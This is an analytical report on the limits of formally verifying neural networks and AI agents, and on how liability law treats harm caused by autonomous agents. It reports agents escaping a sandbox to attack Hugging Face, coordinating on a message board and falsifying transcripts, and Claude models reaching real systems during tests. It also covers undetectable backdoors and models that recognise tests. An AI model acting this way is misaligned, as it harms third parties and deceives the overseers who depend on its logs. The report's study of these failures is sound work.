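|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The simulated drone stays stable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set rules | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not change the class | 123 | 0 | 200 |
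| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes do not change the class | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, so in theory a tool could have to check a 91-digit number of cases. α,β-CROWN nevertheless settled all 186 problems, many in about two seconds. The worst-case count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular problem will be.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of the properties to be verified allowed only one pixel to change. The competition's image generators had up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers could vary.

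The small vision transformers are more relevant to AI agents because nearly all large language models are transformers. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which lets every part of the input influence how the network treats the others. The two in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this set of problems and left out those that a simple method could prove, so 123 out of 200 understates what their tool can do with such networks.

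Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. These proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and it cautions that the set may therefore not reveal when a tool reports false proofs.

A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as large as the larger of these transformers. We should not expect the methods to scale smoothly to a model that size.

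### Small changes and good conduct

Most of the image problems are about whether a small change in the input could change the output. For the vision transformers, "small" means at most one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A proof that the output can't change is useful against an attacker who alters a few pixels, but it doesn't show that the original answer was right. If a model mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one, a robustness proof would show that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

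Some problems do concern actions. The aircraft networks choose a turn, and the drone network controls a simulated flight. In another set, the property had to hold in every state within fixed limits, and the winner proved it in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six. The networks in that set take two to six physical quantities as input, and engineers could write down what safe behaviour meant. So engineers can prove properties of the learned part of a machine that takes final actions if that part is small and its task is narrow.

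The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to language. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another handles medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools then try to prove that the small classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box that encloses the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence.

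The proof covers only the steps after the language model has converted a sentence into numbers. If a new rewording produces numbers outside the box, meaning the range of values the proof covers, the proof doesn't apply to it. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but they may lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that got 83.5% of test images right, and 66% both right and provably stable under small changes. When the same design was trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. A company might accept that loss in a simple safety device, but less readily in an agent bought for its general ability.

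### Too many inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of 20 tokens is

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a black-box verifier, which can only run the model and look at its answers, would in the worst case have to query every possible input, because any input it skipped might be the one that fails. A computer that had tried a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. Agents also read far more than 20 tokens, and each reply from a website or a customer adds more.

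A tool that can inspect the weights doesn't have to try inputs one by one. The proof about f(x), for example, covered infinitely many numbers in two cases. But this works only if arithmetic can describe the set of inputs. Small changes in brightness form a range of numbers, but the different ways of asking for the same payment don't. Even a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse an instruction.

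*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers still lack a complete formal account of robustness for tokens, and that the main verification methods work only on small networks. It also predicts that they will be able to verify some individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That is plausible, given the progress with images, but verifying a few properties would fall well short of guaranteeing how an agent will behave.

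### No agreed specification

A proof requires a mathematical statement of what the model should do, and more computing power would not provide one. Bollig observes that it is incredibly hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that someone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. The same is true of deciding whether an invoice is genuine. People use learned models for such tasks largely because they can't state the rule.

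"Harmless" is even harder to specify. Deleting a folder may be harmless if there is a backup but disastrous otherwise. It would be easy to prove that an agent meets a specification forbidding all deletion, but the agent would be less useful. To forbid only harmful deletion, the specification would need a definition of harm that covers what people value and what would otherwise have happened.

Verifying that a model is honest requires knowing what it believes, and there is no agreed formal definition of what it means for billions of weights to contain a belief. A model that gives a wrong date, for example, may have made a mistake, and proving that it lied would require showing that it represented the right date internally and gave another.

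Engineers can formalise some parts of good conduct. Bollig gives the example of fairness, where a network that grants loans should ignore sensitive features. If s is the applicant's sex and x is everything else in the application, one version of the property is

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x, s and s′.

A network could satisfy this equation and still treat women worse, by relying on a job title that mostly women hold. Proving that the network satisfies the equation would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't show that the network is fair. Language models can help write specifications, though with the translation errors described earlier, but they can't settle people's disagreements.

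### Surroundings that the proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof about a model's outputs would not establish what effects those outputs have. Proving that also requires a model of the world, as in Guaranteed Safe AI, and the world model can be wrong about something basic.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured set-up connected them to the open internet.

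Suppose engineers had proved that the agent would attack only machines it could reach from the test network, and had assumed that all those machines were simulated. They would have concluded that no real system was at risk. The misconfiguration would have made that conclusion false without invalidating the proof.

A failed assumption can also be hard to detect. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Engineers could have verified the network's isolation separately, which would probably have been easier than verifying the model. An agent that deals with customers and other companies' agents has no such simple boundary to check.

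### Backdoors and concealed aims

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only in response to a trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys several ways to plant one. An attacker can tamper with the training data, edit the weights or add a hidden branch to the network's structure.

Retraining removes some backdoors but not others. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor built into the network's structure still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary one worked less than 2%. Human inspection is also unreliable, since only 37% of professional reviewers in a related study noticed an added branch. Attackers do not need access to the original model, because a compromised compiler, the program that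 prepares the network to run on a particular chip, can insert a backdoor afterwards.

It is less clear how common such attacks are. A scanner flagged about 352,000 suspicious issues in 51,700 public models. Some resembled structural backdoors, but nobody had publicly shown that an attacker could trigger them.

In principle, a proof over all inputs would cover the trigger too. But some backdoored weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, so even someone with full access to the model may be unable to detect the backdoor. Unless the cryptography behind these backdoors fails, no fast tool can determine for every network whether it contains a harmful trigger. Such a tool would distinguish a backdoored network from its clean version whenever the clean version had no harmful trigger, which the cryptography is supposed to make infeasible.

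A buyer may therefore be unable to establish that a finished model from an untrusted supplier is clean, and would also need evidence about who trained the model and how. Engineers may still be able to build a particular network that is easy to verify.

A model might also acquire a concealed aim during training without anyone planting it. If engineers could prove that no input leads to a harmful action, they would not need to know the model's aims. Without such a proof, they would want to show that the model has no concealed aim, but they have no formal definition of one and no method for ruling one out.

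### Rounding, compilers and chips

Mathematicians reason about exact numbers, but computers round. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, a computer gives

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Because of rounding, a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can produce a different result. If two possible actions have nearly equal scores, that difference could decide which one an agent takes.

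The competition's organisers used to accept a counterexample that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, and they ran every network in one fixed software environment. The result in a borderline case can still depend on numerical details.

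The verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal. Until it does, some of the results it treats as proofs don't meet the usual standard of formal verification.

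These problems look easier to solve than the missing specification. Engineers can include rounding in the calculation, as the tool PyRAT does for ordinary processors. They can also verify the software that runs a model, as the Keystone project intends to do, though a proof about software still depends on the chip working as its maker describes.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a payment above $10,000. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. This result can be mistaken for a proof that nobody can verify AI.

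Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, which is known as the halting problem. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether a program outputs an excessive payment. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then outputs a payment of $20,000. The new program outputs an excessive payment only if P finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect excessive payments would also reveal whether P finishes.

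Some programs can be verified despite the theorem. The short proof that a payment check enforces its limit, for example, concerns one program, written so that people could reason about it. Engineers can also use a tool that sometimes returns "unknown", as the competition's tools do, and refuse to deploy any program that gets that result.

A language model with a limited input length is even further from what the theorem covers, because it has finitely many possible inputs and does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token. In principle, someone could decide any precisely stated property of its next token by trying every input, but there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, which is too many to try.

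Bollig covers both feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through the layers once, and recurrent networks, which can read sequences of any length. An algorithm can decide a broad class of properties for feed-forward networks, even over infinitely many inputs, but some basic questions about recurrent networks are undecidable.

Agents that can write and run their own programs are closer to the general programs that Rice's theorem covers. If they had unlimited time and storage, no tool could answer every question about every such agent. Limiting their steps and memory would remove this theoretical barrier but not the practical one.

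### Partial routes to a proof

Some researchers are trying to shorten proofs by working out how a model computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this to small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, a brute-force proof would run the model on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. If researchers find that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most attention, they can check how it compares the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers, then calculate how much the rest of the weights could change the result.

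*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. A poor explanation leads to a weak limit or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee. People could therefore let an untrusted AI suggest explanations, just as they can let one write proofs.

The method has so far worked on transformers with one layer and without several standard components of large models. It guarantees a minimum accuracy over a set of inputs, which still allows some wrong answers. The main obstacle is the part of the weights that looks like noise. If 100 leftover effects can each shift the result by up to 0.01, a worst-case proof must allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, for a total shift of 1. If their directions were random, the total would typically be about 0.1. One proposed alternative is to use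 typical-case estimates, but those would no longer guarantee the result.

Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each token and multiplies numbers attached to the moves. Researchers have long had algorithms for comparing automata and checking their properties, so if an automaton behaved almost exactly like a language model, researchers could verify the automaton instead.

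Agarwal and colleagues start with a single-layer transformer. Its attention mechanism computes a weighted average, which a recurrent network can update one token at a time. Their algorithm then fills a table with the model's output for every combination of beginning and ending up to a chosen length, and extracts an automaton from the table.

With 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table already has about 10¹⁰ rows and 10¹⁰ columns, or 10²⁰ entries. The automaton is only an approximation, and the test for whether two systems behave alike is statistical. An agent could therefore differ from its automaton on a rare input, and an attacker might choose that input.

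A third approach gives up on covering all prompts and looks at one at a time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The model chooses each token at random according to probabilities that it calculates, so the possible answers form a branching tree. If a harmful answer begins with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of that branch is

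0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

The total probability of harm must be at least 0.0005. Finding more harmful branches can only raise this lower limit, so it holds even if the search missed most of the tree.

The search can find dangers that sampling misses. For one prompt, a small Llama model gave no harmful answers in ordinary sampling, but the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Sampling showed only, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below about 5%. The true value could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

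A company that wants to deploy an agent needs a proven upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, because a lower limit can only prove that harm is possible. One could calculate an upper limit by adding up the probabilities of all the harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. This works if the model must reply with a single token, such as "approve" or "refuse", but when longer answers are allowed, there are usually far too many possible answers to add up.

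The results also depend heavily on how "harmful" is defined. In several of the experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed words. For a question about explosives, the words were the names of three acids, so an ordinary chemistry lesson could be counted as harmful.

This work has not shown that proofs about large models are mathematically impossible. But its results cover only toy models and single prompts, and even with better methods, people would still have to decide what counts as harm.

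### Evidence short of proof

Companies already use large models to take final actions, so they have to judge the risk with weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, could lead a model to cause a catastrophe.

The argument resembles a safety case and consists of claims about likelihood. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic bases that second judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

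Different kinds of evidence about a model provide less combined support if they could fail for the same reason, as separately written programs often do. For example, experience with earlier models and tests of current ones could both mislead if models recognised when they were being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, since models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not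 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Such evidence can support a decision to use a particular model for now. It can't support the same decision about a much more capable successor, because the main reason for confidence, the model's limited abilities, would be gone. A proof about a spending cap still holds when a company installs a better model behind the cap. The reassurance from limited abilities may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal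 data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

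## How the law in force treats an agent that acts alone

When an agent acting without human approval harms someone, the victim has to rely mostly on laws that legislators and judges made with other products in mind. Liability under these laws doesn't usually depend on whether a person approved the harmful step. Courts consider whether a company supplied a defective product or acted carelessly, so the victim nearly always has somebody to sue. Whether she recovers any money depends on the kind of loss and on what she can prove.

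### Software as a product in the European Union

The strictest general rule is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It lists software as a product, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice.

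The new rules apply to products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text, which the European Parliament summary follows, said after 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed the date. Agents released on or before 8 December stay under the old law, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

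Member states have until 9 December to bring their laws into line with the directive. A directive binds governments, so a person who sues a company generally has to rely on national law. In a country that misses the deadline, victims would have to sue under the older national rules, which judges would interpret to fit the directive as far as the wording allows.

Suppose a software firm builds a household assistant on another company's model. The firm is liable for the assistant as its manufacturer, and the model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The victim can claim the full amount from either. Neither can exclude its liability in its terms of service, and the firm still owes the full amount if a hacker's instructions helped cause the damage. If the firm is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

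A business that uses the assistant counts as a manufacturer only if it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it. Otherwise, claims against it depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive.

The directive also compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
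|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong dose and injures her | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as loss of data not used for professional purposes |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the victim is a company and the data are professional |
| Cancels a stranger's hotel room, costing her $400 | No, because she loses money without injury or damage to her property or data |
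| Pays a forged invoice | No, because the company loses only money |

Europe's strict liability rule therefore leaves out much of the harm that agents can do at work. The stranger with the cancelled room would have to bring a claim under national law, and in many countries that would mean showing that someone was careless.

### Evidence and presumptions

If the household assistant is meant to remove duplicate photographs but deletes a family's only copies, the family must prove that the assistant was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

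The family probably can't tell what went wrong inside the model. Under the directive, once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the assistant's logs, test results and earlier complaints. The order must be proportionate and respect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form, rather than as a file of billions of weights.

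The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Deleting the only copy of a photograph while looking for duplicates may well be an obvious malfunction. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of that defect.

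The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely. The family therefore doesn't have to trace the deletion to particular weights in the model.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and formal verification could help. If engineers had proved that a runtime check never allows the assistant to delete a file that has no second copy, and the logs showed that the check was running, the court would have good reason to suspect that something else deleted the photographs. General test results would be weaker evidence.

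### When nobody could have found the defect

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. "Objective" means that the company's own ignorance is no excuse. A developer that ran no tests can't use this defence if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem.

At first sight, the defence suits large learned models well, because a developer could argue that nobody can verify such a model and that no known method would have found the prompt that led to the deletion.

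Finding a defect is much easier than proving there is none. If the assistant deletes the only copy of a file once in every 10,000 clean-ups, 30,000 representative trials have about a 95% chance of exposing the flaw. The defence depends only on whether someone could have found this defect, so when a failure is common, the developer gains little by arguing that nobody can verify the model.

Rare failures are harder to judge, and much depends on how the court describes the defect. The court could say the defect was the model's reaction to one peculiar file name, which perhaps nobody could have found. Or it could say the defect was that the assistant could delete files permanently with no backup and no runtime check, which anyone who looked at the design could have noticed. The family would argue for the second description, and it seems the better one where a simple safeguard would have prevented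 the harm whatever the model did.

The defence that nobody could have discovered the problem also weakens over time. The relevant knowledge can include scientific findings made while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can send updates has that control. A developer whose assistant destroys one family's photographs in January will struggle to use this defence in March.

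The defence looks strongest for a hidden backdoor of the kind that cryptography makes infeasible to detect.

The rules are too recent for courts to have settled these questions, and the answers may differ between countries. Member states that already deny manufacturers the defence that science could not yet detect a defect may continue to do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also remove the defence for further categories of product if that serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country could try to do this for AI agents, on the ground that their users should not bear the losses from such defects.

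### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has removed one possible defence without creating a new kind of liability. AB 316, in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author said it was motivated by cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

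The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It covers developers, deployers and users, but a defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which of these arguments defendants could still make.

If the travel company's agent cancels the stranger's room in California, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. But the stranger still has to prove her claim. Under the state's general negligence rule, which the California Legislature's analysis of the bill restates, she would have to show, for example, that a careful company would have limited the agent to its own customers' bookings.

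The company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen a booking agent cancelling a stranger's room. This is close to the argument that AB 316 forbids, because autonomy often makes an agent's acts hard to foresee. The law stops a company from using autonomy as a complete defense, but the company can still cite unpredictability to argue that it took reasonable care. That argument will weaken as reports of such incidents accumulate.

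### American negligence, product and agency law

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Weil wants courts to change this.

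Carelessness can sometimes be proved without examining the inside of the model. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, compares the problem to an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event itself. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that cancels a stranger's booking, which has no innocent explanation. It would help less with an agent that makes a bad investment, because careful investors lose money too.

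Courts have so far dealt more with chatbots than with agents. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. American courts don't have to follow the decision, but it shows that a judge may give little weight to the argument that AB 316 bans.

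In the United States, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

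Public authorities have since brought larger cases. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Plaintiffs normally plead several theories at once, but here the range also reflects doubt about which of them fits a chatbot.

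The leading case on automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns decisions, which are closer to final actions than conversation is. Derek Mobley says that software from Workday, which many employers use to screen applicants, rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had given it part of the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed nationwide on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

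In the Workday case, "agent" has its agency-law meaning of a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. Workday can be an agent in this sense, but its software can't, because software is not a legal person. An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful. If software counted as an employee, companies would face something close to strict liability for harm done by their AI agents. Under current law, victims generally have to show that the company itself was at fault.

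Axios reported that a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If a receptionist had done this for her employer, the employer might well be liable. But a person who lost their place to an AI agent would have to show fault in the user's request or the developer's safeguards.

Contract law is more settled. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So a company whose agent orders the wrong paper usually can't cancel the order just because nobody approved it.

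### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Instead, agents acting without human approval escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

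METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so it is better evidence of what the agents did than of how careful the company was.

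#### Who could have foreseen it

Most of the evidence on foresight comes from OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios also reports the alert of 27 June, citing the company's technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
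| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | With Artifactory rebuilt, agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it discloses its involvement |

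Foreseeability looks like one of the easier points for a claimant to prove, because negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. By early July, people at OpenAI had seen agents escape their restrictions and reach the internet, and the company was testing those agents on their ability to hack. OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company can still argue that nobody foresaw the particular attack, which combined several previously unknown flaws. The managers who handled the July outage also didn't know about the message board.

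#### Who controlled it

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so the usual difficulty of dividing responsibility among separate parties does not arise. It also made the decisions that matter most for negligence, such as letting the test continue in June and resuming tests in July. A claimant could criticise those decisions without explaining why any agent acted as it did.

Security flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face also contributed, as did 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Some of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AB 316 allows OpenAI to present evidence that other parties were at fault, which might reduce what it owes but is unlikely to excuse it altogether.

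#### What a claimant would have to prove

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. OpenAI's report offers unusually good evidence of carelessness. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models but did not run those monitors on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for public versions of ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

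Hugging Face could name a precaution that OpenAI already used elsewhere and argue that it would have prevented the harm, which is often the hardest part of a case about AI. OpenAI could reply that the monitoring it describes dates from August, after the company had studied the attack, and that the July version might have missed the attack. OpenAI might also argue that a test of dangerous abilities has to run with fewer safeguards, which could justify removing restrictions on the model but would hardly justify failing to monitor it.

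A court that orders a company to disclose its agents' logs can't assume that they are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, by making a different command appear in place of the one they had run.

It may be harder to show a loss that the law will compensate. Hugging Face would have had to investigate the breach and replace stolen credentials, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Laws against hacking avoid that problem but usually require someone to have gained access knowingly or intentionally. It is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a company whose staff neither ordered the attack nor knew of it.

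California's suit avoids some of these obstacles because the state is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face's losses. The state sued in San Francisco on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also seeks penalties.

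To win, the state will have to prove that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading, or that they unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Those incidents would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable if many of them happened before July, but much weaker evidence if most happened later.

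The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July revealed the attack. In both versions, OpenAI did not notice the break-in for about a week.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Common practice can help a defendant in a negligence case, but it doesn't settle the case, because a whole industry can be careless. A public interest law firm has brought a separate suit over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

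Hugging Face could not claim under the new European directive, because the attack happened before the directive applied and companies can't claim under it. Product law also fits badly when an agent causes harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype "not intended for release", and after a later attack of this kind, a developer could argue that it never supplied the product.

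### Whether the law requires a proof

Neither the directive nor AB 316 requires formal verification, nor does any general rule of American negligence law. A company may let an agent take final actions without a proof and deal with the consequences afterwards, but the missing proof can count against the company in some circumstances.

Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a victim can't win just by pointing to a competitor's product with a verified runtime check. The victim would have to show that people were entitled to expect that level of safety. If legislators made verification mandatory for some agents, a court would presume that an unverified one was defective when the requirement was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A company that sells a runtime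 check as a safety device is therefore in a weak position if the check lets through what it was supposed to block.

In an American negligence case, the victim could argue that a careful company would have used a verified check, at least for something as simple as a spending cap. It would be much harder to argue that the company should have verified the model itself, since a court is unlikely to find a company careless for lacking a proof that nobody knows how to produce.

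The Hugging Face case shows why a claimant may prefer simpler arguments to ones about formal proof, even for ordinary software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got out. Even if engineers had proved that the sandbox could contact only Artifactory, that property could have held throughout the attack, because the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, which OpenAI had connected so that it could download packages. A useful proof would also have had to cover Artifactory, a large program from another company with flaws that nobody had yet found. A claimant could far more easily persuade a judge that OpenAI should have switched on the monitors it already had.

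## What the current liability proposals would require

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to change who pays when an agent causes harm. Some proposals would make developers pay more often, while others would shield developers that publish documents about how they manage risk. None of the leading proposals would require a formal proof before an agent can act without human approval.

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in draft in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability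 claim against AI developers. None of these bills had become law by 4 December 2026.

Vermont legislators introduced a bill, H.792, titled *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills that any state legislator could introduce: the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* and the stricter *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act.

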